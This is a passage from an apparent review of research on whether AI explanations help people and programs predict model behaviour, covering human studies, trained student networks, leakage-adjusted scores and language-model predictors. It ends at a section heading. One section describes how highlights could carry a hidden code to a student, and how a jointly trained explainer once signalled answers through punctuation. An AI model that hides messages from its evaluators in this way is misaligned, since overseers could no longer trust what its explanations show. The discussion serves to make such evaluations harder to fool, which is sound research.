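Only two of the 20 estimates are clearly above zero, and about one would be by chance if none of the explanations had any effect. But the intervals are so wide that the study would usually have missed a real gain of five points, so it gives little evidence either way about whether these explanations help.

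Colin and colleagues object that participants always made their first round of predictions without explanations. By the second round they had already seen every question, and in the test on new inputs they had also studied the examples twice. We expect the extra practice to inflate the gains, so it probably doesn't explain why most of them were small.

One of the altered film reviews shows how a true explanation can fail to help people predict a model. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and according to the anchor explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied and participants had to guess. Across all kinds of explanation, 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct. Participants' ratings of the explanations also didn't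 reliably indicate which ones would help them predict.

### When heat maps help people learn

Colin and colleagues' own experiment was much larger, with 1,150 participants recruited online. After screening, each of its three tasks had about 240 people in eight groups. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images. Six groups studied images with heat maps from different methods. The baseline group saw the same images and outputs without maps. The last group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the image, regardless of the classifier, to control for the possibility that any map makes people pay more attention.

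| Task and group | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, no map | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| – irrelevant map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| – GradCAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Leaves, no map | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| – irrelevant map | 72.0% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| – SmoothGrad | 83.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Two kinds of fox, no map | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| – irrelevant map | 60.7% | 59.2% | 48.5% |
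| – SmoothGrad | 50.3% | 55.0% | 61.4% |

With about 30 people answering seven questions each, any of these figures could easily be off by several points, but the gain on huskies and wolves is too large to be sampling error. The classifier was using the background, which GradCAM highlighted, and people who saw the GradCAM maps scored about 20 points higher after every session than people who didn't. Without maps, most people apparently didn't notice after fifteen examples that the classifier was using the background.

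On the leaves, the maps seem mainly to have made learning faster. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, put people 13 points ahead after five examples, but only 8 after fifteen. People learned more from five examples with maps than from fifteen without them. Testing people only at the end would have missed much of the difference in teaching efficiency.

None of the six methods made a reliable difference on the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights a snowy background, people learn nearly everything they need to know. But if maps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people still have to work out whether the size, shape or colour of the ears matters. Across the tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions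 of the two classes looked more alike. Standard tests of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would help, and some of the methods that scored best on them were among the least useful.

### Showing people the whole model

If a model is simple enough, an explanation can include all of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such explanations with models that predict apartment prices in New York. One model used two features. It started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other model used those two features and six more.

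In the first of four experiments, about 1,000 people saw one of these models, either with its formula or as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the same predicted prices for ten practice apartments, so the black-box groups are a proper control for the effect of seeing the formula. Participants then guessed what the model would predict for twelve more apartments. A fifth group of 252 people estimated prices without a model.

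People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors, and those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest, larger on average than those of people who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this second result only afterwards, but found it again when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices. Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the model's prediction from the formula on the screen, but most people were evidently unwilling or unable to do eight multiplications for each apartment. The numbers may also have distracted them from the patterns they had seen in the practice examples.

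Being able to predict the model didn't help people notice its mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the models priced it far too high because they gave so much weight to bathrooms. When participants gave their own estimates, those who had seen a formula corrected this error less than those who hadn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula drew attention away from the apartment's odd layout. In a later experiment with 800 people, a message pointing out the layout removed the difference. The difference was also absent when 1,000 people in another experiment estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model.

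### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Someone who works with a model may only need to predict when it will be right. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a way to choose examples that teach people to do this.

The modelled learner uses a nearest-neighbour rule, treating a new case like the most similar cases it remembers. It starts with a habit, such as relying on the model when unsure of its own answer. Each taught example comes with a lesson ("rely on the model" or "answer yourself") and a radius within which the learner applies it. If a new case falls within the radius of several examples, the learner takes a vote of their lessons, giving more weight to more similar examples. If it falls within none, the learner follows its habit.

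The teacher builds the lesson one example at a time, always adding the example and radius that most reduce the learner's errors on a pool of past cases. In the strict version of the method, the same choice must be best for every pooled case within the radius. Another example then never does harm, and it helps less if earlier examples already cover the same cases. Under these conditions Mozannar and colleagues prove that

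L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(best) + (1/e) · L(habit),

where L is the learner's loss on the pool after the chosen lesson, after the best possible lesson of the same length, or with no lesson.

This is because each example the teacher picks closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap between the learner and the best possible lesson of m examples. Adding all m examples from that lesson would close the gap, so at least one of them must close 1/m of it, and the teacher picks an example at least as good as that one. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. If the learner would make 100 errors with no examples and 20 after the best lesson, it makes at most 49 after the teacher's lesson.

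The guarantee applies only to the modelled learner. In one simulation with 30 examples, the learner was 6 percentage points less accurate than the best possible rule when the teacher knew everything about the learner. The gap was 13 points when the teacher didn't know which questions the learner would get wrong, and 17 points with no teaching.

Mozannar and colleagues then taught people with nine examples. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or pressed a button to let an AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on others. The 150 participants were split evenly into three groups. One group had the chosen lesson, and another had a lesson with examples selected using LIME. The third had no lesson but could see the AI's answer to each question before deciding, so it isn't a plain baseline.

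| Score for overlap with the correct answer (0–100) | Chosen lesson | LIME lesson | No lesson, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The chosen lesson made up for not seeing the AI's answers. But the AI's average score over all the questions was 46.7, so people who left questions to it after the lesson chose those questions only slightly better than at random.

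The AI's behaviour followed a simple rule, and participants wrote down what they had learned from each example. Even so, only 25 of the 50 people who had the chosen lesson identified the right topics, compared with 14 of 50 after the LIME lesson. Within the chosen-lesson group, the 25 who identified the topics scored 62.8 overall and the other 25 scored 53.5. We can't attribute all of that difference to the lesson, because people who are better at finding a pattern may also be better at answering questions about a passage.

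### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Most of these participants were new to predicting the model. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with four chess grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it may use concepts that even the best players don't know. The researchers searched its internal representations for such concepts.

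Many patterns inside a network might be impossible to teach. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues describes a filter that kept only the concepts another AI agent could learn. Testing whether concepts could be taught let the researchers reject most of the unpromising ones before taking up a grandmaster's time. A program might still learn a concept that no person could, so they also had to test the concepts on people.

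The study compared the grandmasters' play before and after they studied AlphaZero's moves, and concluded that AlphaZero's concepts could be passed on to human experts. This is interesting evidence that a model can teach people something new, but it comes from only four people. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice unless similar players practise without the lessons.

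### A few minutes with a large network

The training in most of these experiments was very short. Colin and colleagues' participants saw 15 outputs from a two-class classifier, which carry at most 15 bits of information about it. Hase and Bansal's participants saw 16 outputs before their first predictions. The control group of Yang and colleagues saw none, so its correct predictions came from what people already believed about photographs and networks. Explanations can carry far more information than these outputs, but people need time to absorb it. In the 2021 experiment, participants took about 15 minutes for 150 trials, or about six seconds per trial, and those with the full explanation had ten images to look at in that time.

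Prior beliefs make the gains hard to compare across studies. When people expect a network to be right, an explanation can raise their score by teaching them something about its decision function, or merely by reminding them that it makes mistakes. Hase and Bansal largely avoided this problem by making the model right on half of the inputs and checking that participants knew it, so general suspicion couldn't improve anyone's score. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves, which people have few expectations about. Yang and colleagues could have tested the effect of such a reminder separately by telling another control group that the network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs.

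## Experiments with trained student models

Unlike a person, a program can start again from scratch for each explanation. Researchers can train a network on thousands of the target model's outputs, train an identical network on the same outputs with explanations added, and compare the two. Pruthi and colleagues built their test of explanations on this idea, in a 2020 preprint that later appeared in the journal TACL:

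1. They run the target model on n inputs and record its outputs.
2. They train one "student" network on the inputs and outputs alone.
3. They train another student on the same inputs and outputs, plus an explanation of each output.
4. They give both students new inputs without explanations and count how often each matches the target model.

The simulation gain is the difference between the two students' simulation accuracies. Neither student learns which outputs were correct, so both imitate the target model's mistakes as well as its correct outputs.

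### Learning from highlighted words

Most of the explanations in these experiments are highlighted words, which an ordinary text classifier can't take as input. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways to train a student on them.

The first, attention regularisation, uses the student's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its prediction. The training penalises the student for spreading its attention differently from the highlights:

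loss = error on the outputs + λ · KL(highlights ‖ student's attention).

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose the explanation highlights 10 words of a review, so that each should get a tenth of the attention. If the student divides a share s of its attention evenly among those words, the divergence is log₂(1/s) bits. It is one bit when the highlighted words get half the attention, and zero when they get all of it. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would reward disagreement, but the text makes the intention clear.)

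The second method, multitask learning, trains the student to do two jobs with mostly the same weights. It predicts the target model's output and also marks the words that the explanation highlights:

loss = −Σ [log p(output | input) + log p(highlights | input)].

If the highlighted words help to determine the output, learning to find them should also improve the predictions.

To check that students could learn from good explanations, the researchers first used people in place of the target model. Annotators had labeled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported their judgments. The student was BERT, a standard language model at the time.

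| Reviews studied | No highlights | Multitask learning | Attention regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

With attention regularisation, the gain falls from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the number of reviews doubles. The benefit looks larger when measured in examples saved. A student with highlights did slightly better after 600 reviews than one without them after 1,200, so the highlights helped at least as much as 600 more reviews.

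The highlights are efficient only if examples are the scarce resource, because the saving disappears if we count bits. A verdict takes one bit, and specifying which 20 words of a 200-word review to highlight takes about 90 more. Not counting the reviews themselves, 600 verdicts with highlights take about 54,600 bits, while 1,200 verdicts alone take 1,200.

The gain also depends on how the student uses the explanation. For a question-answering task, annotators linked phrases in each question to the phrases in a passage that referred to the same thing, such as "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". Attention regularisation uses only the fact that these words matter. With 500 examples, it raised the score for overlap with the right answer from 28.9 to 31.2. A third method used the same explanations but also trained the student to attend from each question phrase to the matching phrase in the passage, and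 raised the score to 37.3.

### Ranking the ways to highlight

Pruthi and colleagues then explained a real target model, a BERT network that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. They compared seven methods of scoring words and highlighted the top 10% from each, so that every method conveyed about the same amount of information. The methods often highlighted different words. Only 15% of the words that LIME highlighted were also among those with the highest attention weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

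The table shows some of the simulation accuracies. The BERT students used attention regularisation, and the BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions, used multitask learning.

| Highlighted words | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| A code for the output | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
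| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| The target model's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Attention did best overall. BERT students without explanations needed 4,000 reviews to reach 93.6% and 8,000 to reach 94.9%, while students given attention highlights needed about a quarter as many. LIME and plain gradients were among the least useful methods.

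Attention highlights raised the BiLSTM student's accuracy by 7 points, but random highlights raised it by nearly 5, presumably because practising any second task helped this student. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline than no highlights. Attention highlights beat that baseline by 1 to 3.3 points for every student and number of reviews.

The ranking of methods was fairly stable. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across different students and ways of learning, τ averaged 0.52, so about three in four pairs came out in the same order. Pruthi and colleagues also report an average of 0.95 when they changed one student's size and training settings. That figure doesn't match the ranks they print for four of the five settings, which give an average of about 0.66.

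Other tests can rank explanation methods differently. LIME came first on two common measures of how much the target model's output changes when it is given only the highlighted words, or everything except them. LIME has an advantage on these measures because it chooses which words to highlight by running the model on reviews with words missing.

### Explanations that hide the answer

The "code for the output" in the table is a deliberate cheat that highlights the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one, regardless of the words. If the test included these highlights, a student could score 100% through leakage alone.

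Students don't see explanations during the test, so this code is useless to BERT students, which did worse with it than with no highlights. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their test resists such tricks. The BiLSTM is a partial exception, since the code raised its accuracy by 6 points with 4,000 reviews and by less than a point with 8,000, though they don't mark the 6-point difference as statistically significant. Comparing with random highlights would have removed most of this false gain too.

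Withholding explanations during testing also means that an explanation would score zero if it helped someone understand one surprising output but didn't teach a rule that carries over to other inputs.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the explanations in the test and tried to correct for leakage instead. They studied explanations written in English, where some leakage is hard to avoid. A trained network called T5 predicted each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it was right from the explanation alone, they classed that explanation as leaking. Their score is

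LAS = ½ (gain on leaking examples + gain on non-leaking examples),

where each gain is the simulation gain over seeing the input alone.

Suppose explanations leak on 80 of 100 examples, raising accuracy by 25 points on those 80 and lowering it by 5 points on the other 20. The ordinary gain is 19 points, but the adjusted score is 10.

The correction made a large difference on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. T5 predicted 92.3% of the answers from one network that Hase and colleagues tested when it had the network's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when it had theirs. After the correction, the network's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7.

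By this measure, people's explanations leaked 85% of the time on these questions and 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence implies another. On the second task, the adjusted score gives the 3% of examples that don't leak as much weight as all the others. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be high if all but one do. Suppose T5 gets 70% right without explanations and every explanation but one states the answer. The gain on the leaking examples is then 30 points. The adjusted score is 65 if the remaining explanation corrects a wrong prediction, 15 if it changes nothing, and −35 if it makes a correct prediction wrong.

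The adjustment reduces the influence of leakage on the score but does not remove it. It still counts the gain on leaking examples, so an explanation that only restates the answer earns credit whenever the student could not predict that answer from the input alone.

### Explanations that hand over the model

Even when a student is tested without explanations, the explanations it receives during training could contain all the target model's weights. A student that loaded them would match every output. Pruthi and colleagues call this an apparent "bug" in their framework. To address it, they allow only forms of explanation that people can understand, such as highlighted words, and use students whose design differs from the target model's.

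Restricting the form limits how much information each explanation can hold, but the total can still be large. At 90 bits per review, the highlights on 1,000 reviews could encode a message of nearly 13,000 characters. That is far too short to contain BERT's weights, which number over 100 million, but long enough to describe its behavior in detail. The highlights would look like random words to a person. The students in these experiments couldn't read such a message because they didn't have the code, so much of the protection against hidden messages comes from using ordinary students that had no chance to develop a shared code with the explainer.

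Varying the students has a similar effect, since a trick designed for one network is less likely to work on another. It doesn't rule out using the target model's weights as the explanation, because a student of any design could run the target model if its programmers let it. Averaging over several students can also hide the fact that an explanation is excellent for one kind of learner and useless to the rest.

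Excluding a complete copy of the weights also means deciding that the score should be informative about learners who can't run the copy, such as people.

### Training the explainer to teach

If student accuracy measures an explanation's quality, researchers can also train an explainer to raise that accuracy. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) does this for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the words. The explainer combines these weights into one heat map, and training adjusts only how much each head contributes. For film reviews there were 48 heads, so the explainer had 48 adjustable numbers, φ.

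Training it involves two nested optimisations. The inner one trains a student, with weights θ, to match the target model's outputs and the explainer's heat maps:

θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises [output mismatch + β · heat-map mismatch] on the training inputs.

The outer one chooses the mixture whose student does best on other inputs, without explanations:

φ* = the φ that minimises [output mismatch of the student θ*(φ)] on held-out inputs.

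Solving this exactly would mean training a new student for every mixture. Instead, the method alternates between updating the student and updating the mixture. After each training step, the program calculates how a slight change in each head's share would alter the student's next step, and whether that would improve its predictions on the held-out inputs. It then adjusts the shares accordingly. The target model never changes.

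Fernandes and colleagues tried this on classifying film reviews, sorting photographs into 100 categories, and scoring the quality of translations. They measured simulation accuracy for the first two tasks and the correlation between the student's scores and the target model's for the third.

| Task and number of examples | No explanations | Best fixed method | Learned explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
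| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Photographs, 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Photographs, 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Translations, 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translations, 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

(Each figure is the median of five students.)

The learned explainer had its largest advantage on film reviews, where students learned as much from 500 examples with its heat maps as from 2,000 with those of the best fixed method. On the other tasks, it was at most slightly better than the best fixed method.

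Two things may make the film-review result look better than it is. The figure of 500 examples doesn't count the held-out inputs, for which the outer optimisation also uses the target model's outputs. The students trained without explanations were also weak. In comparison, Pruthi and colleagues' students without explanations matched their own target model on 92.6% of reviews after 2,000 examples, so some of the gain here may come from improving a student that was learning badly.

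The fixed methods also ranked differently than in the earlier study. Pruthi and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was one of the best methods on film reviews. Fernandes and colleagues found that it helped a little with 500 reviews but lowered accuracy with 1,000 and 2,000. The two teams used different networks, and one highlighted the top tenth of words while the other used the full set of scores. Rankings that are stable within one study may therefore not hold in a different set-up.

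When an explainer and a student are trained together, the explainer may learn to signal the answers through a code. Fernandes and colleagues say that an earlier system, which showed explanations during the test, sometimes learned to highlight only punctuation or common words as such a signal. Their own explainer is less likely to do this because its student is tested without explanations, so a code would not help the student then. The explainer also uses the same 48 numbers for every review, which limits its ability to encode answers.

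They also compared the learned explainer's heat maps with what people would highlight. On film reviews, it scored a word that people had highlighted above one that they hadn't 73% of the time, compared with 68% for an equal mixture of all heads. The best single head reached 75%, but finding it required the human highlights. For photographs, three volunteers ranked heat maps from four methods by how closely each matched the way they would explain such a decision, and the learned explainer came first. These checks show that its explanations look natural to people, but nobody tested whether they help people predict the target model.

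### Newer students

These students were small by today's standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what current networks can learn from an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) repeated the test with a three-billion-parameter language model as the student and three larger language models as targets. The targets answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the student had to predict their answers to different questions about the same passages. Two versions of the student each wrote an answer and an explanation, but only one was trained on the target model's explanations.

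Explanations that named the most influential sentences or words did not help this student, changing the share of exactly matching answers by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. The same sentences did help a language model that could read them during the test. Training on the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, improved the student's score by 15.3 points when the target was Llama 3 and by 3.3 when it was Mistral.

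Highlights may have failed because a modern student can already find the relevant part of a passage. In the 2020 experiments, explanations from a question-answering network added 7.9 points after 250 examples and nothing after 16,000. The training method may also matter. Hong and Roth trained the student to write out the explanation. This resembles multitask learning, which barely helped with question answering in the 2020 experiments, even when people wrote the explanations.

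It is also unclear why chains of thought succeed. A student that practises reasoning may get better at answering questions, and so match the target model more often where the target is right. Scoring the student's predictions separately on questions the target gets wrong would show whether the student had learned anything particular to that model.

### Do students stand in for people?

Pruthi and colleagues also ran their test on 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 film reviews with highlights and then predicted the target model's outputs on 20 more. People who had seen random highlights got 75% right, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant. With ten people in each group, the study was very unlikely to detect a gap as small as the one between attention and random highlights in the experiments with student networks, which was about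 three points.

Hase and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which three of them took T5's place for 600 predictions with and without explanations. They agreed with T5 on whether an explanation leaked in 78% of cases, but agreed much less about which explanations helped. The explanation changed whether T5 was right in 244 cases, and it had the same effect on the human predictor in only 73 of those. Usually it didn't change whether the human was right.

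*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* compared programs with larger groups of people on three kinds of question. The programs and the people both saw the explanations during the test, so the results show whether an explanation contains the answer and whether people can find it.

| Question | Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
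| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Would raising this feature raise the output? | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Did the training data contain a certain error? | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

(The program had 16 training examples for the first question and 1,000 for the second. For the third, it saw 1,000 of the model's inputs and outputs at a time.)

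Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can fail to answer the second question, and SHAP helped neither the program nor the people answer it. LIME estimates a slope, which is nearly the answer itself. The program learned to use LIME almost perfectly, while people averaged 69% and varied widely, apparently because only some of them worked out how to read it.

These results suggest that trained programs are more useful for ruling explanations out than for choosing among the rest. If a program can't find the answer in an explanation after 1,000 examples, a person given 15 probably won't either, unless the person has relevant knowledge that the program lacks. But people may still miss an answer that the program can find. The researchers recommend using the method to decide which explanations to try on people, and warn against reading its scores as estimates of human accuracy.

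According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a program that overestimates people's accuracy can still rank explanations correctly if it overestimates by a similar amount for each one. On the first question in the table, the program overestimated by 11.6 to 13.4 points. People's averages were at least 5 points apart, so their order stayed the same. On the second, it overestimated by 11.7 points without an explanation and 23.5 with SHAP, which put SHAP ahead of no explanation even though people had done slightly worse with it.

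Researchers can measure these errors only by testing people, so a stand-in saves effort only if its errors on past studies predict its errors on new ones. The evidence on this now comes mostly from using language models in place of participants. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one human study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models matched people better than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* argues that one study in one field is a narrow basis, and extends the comparison to 14 models and five studies.

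## Experiments with language models as explainers and predictors

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary English, and a second language model can read the explanation and predict what the first will do next. Researchers can therefore score thousands of explanations without recruiting people or training a new student for each method. Their usual test is counterfactual simulation, in which the learner, known as the predictor, sees the target model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one.

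*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to written explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and researchers can check by asking it. In one real case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork. That explanation was sensible about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was also hard to find there, and GPT-4 said it was not.

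To do this on a larger scale, Chen and colleagues had language models write several follow-up questions for each explanation. Annotators decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied to each one, using common knowledge to fill the gaps. This gave two scores:

- Precision is the share of follow-ups with an implied answer on which the target model gives that answer.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between those follow-ups. ("All birds can fly" bears on more varied questions than "eagles can fly" does.)

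On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were (about 0.02).

These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without them. The target models got about 76% of StrategyQA's own questions right. If they did as well on the follow-ups, a reader who ignored the explanations and gave the correct answers would have matched the models' answers about 76% of the time. Precision also leaves out the 41% of follow-ups to which the explanation implied no answer, so an explanation that implies very few answers can score well and teach almost nothing. Later studies therefore have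 the predictor answer with and without the explanation, and report the difference.

### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this design on 18 target models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their questions came from seven datasets of simple records. For example, a record might list a patient's age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, and the target model had to decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain its decision. For six of the datasets, the follow-up was another real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids nonsensical follow-ups, such as patients with medically inconsistent histories. The seventh dataset, a set of moral dilemmas, needed its own method. Five smaller or cheaper language models made predictions on 7,000 pairs of questions.

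Gains are hard to compare when predictors start from different levels, so Mayne and colleagues divide the simulation gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (A(g_E) − A(g₀)) / (1 − A(g₀)).

For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors' average accuracy was 74.00% without explanations and 81.38% with them. The gain is 7.38 points out of a possible 26.00, so the explanations removed 28.4% of the errors.

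Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Normalising can change the order of the models. Qwen 3 8B's explanations added 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's added 7.8, but Gemini 3 Flash has the higher normalised gain because its predictors had fewer errors to remove. Explanations for most models cannot score 100%, because those models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%.

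Without explanations, the predictors often expected the answer to change when it didn't, and some of the gain comes from correcting this. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake on 35% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same, and on 18% after reading the explanations. To test whether any decent argument for the original answer would have the same effect, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

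The target model's own explanations did better than the substitutes in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed on a follow-up in which the employee had a longer tenure and more education, and all five predictors were right only when given the target model's own explanation.

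Even so, the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the target model. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be too strong, because each substitute explained a different model's decision and came from a model that had never studied the target. The comparison shows that models can agree for different reasons and that their explanations partly reflect those reasons, but it doesn't test whether an outsider who had seen many of the target's answers would have written less useful explanations.

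Some explanations seemed to mislead the predictors. For 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs, depending on the target model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call such cases "highly misleading", but they didn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so their count probably includes some questions that were just hard.

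### People became more confident

The predictors in that study were all programs, whereas *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports on 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on StrategyQA questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

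Their notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but that the follow-up often changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. People did worst on questions that reversed an assumption, such as one that replaced the king of France with a president and asked whether the president would visit Berlin. They scored 36% on these questions before reading explanations and 40% after, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

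Two language models that took the same kind of test gained far more from explanations, about 31 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. These gains may be inflated, because explanations may have raised the scores partly by making the models more willing to answer. The models could decline to guess, and refusals probably counted as errors, since the weaker model's accuracy without explanations on one kind of question was only 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

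The models did benefit from explanations in one way that matters to users. A predictor tends to assume that the target model will repeat its first answer, even a wrong one. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its after-the-fact explanations made the stronger predictor 25 to 30 points less likely to assume GPT-4 would repeat it on follow-ups written by language models.

### Reasoning, sentences and single words

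Hong and Roth compared six kinds of explanation, using the same three target models and Wikipedia questions as their test of trained students. This time the predictor, GPT-5 mini, could read the explanation before predicting the target model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the simulation gain in percentage points.

| What the predictor read | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
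|---|---|---|---|
| The target model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The sentence and word, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that a single word gives too little context and that fluent writing doesn't make an explanation more useful. But it's odd that rewriting a sentence removes most of its value, and the set-up may be the reason. They say the predictor sees the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the predictor worked from those prompts, a quoted sentence would help simply by showing the predictor part of the passage.

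Several of their results fit this reading. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor answered 1890, although the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, founded in 1263. Given the target model's reasoning, which noted the discrepancy, the predictor correctly expected the model to give no answer. Rewriting also drops facts that a follow-up might be about. One quoted sentence states that Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805, but the rewritten version omits the 1804 invention. Even a randomly chosen sentence produced a gain of 4.5 points for Llama 3. The influential sentence produced a much larger gain, perhaps because follow-ups often concern the same part of the passage.

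The results from the trained students support the same conclusion. These students could see the passage during the test, and step-by-step reasoning helped them but the influential sentences did not. For Mistral, though, after-the-fact explanations helped the student slightly more than reasoning did (a gain of 4.3 points compared with 3.3), so the two tests differ even on which kind of explanation is best.

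Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model.

| Target model | With its own reasoning | With Llama 3's | With Mistral's | With Qwen 2.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.0 | – | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 | – | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 | – |

Each model's own reasoning helped most, but reasoning from another model produced 79% to 98% of the gain. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result with quite different questions. Much of what these explanations teach is how to do the task, which helps a learner predict any model that does the task well.

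### Turning prompt edits into checked claims

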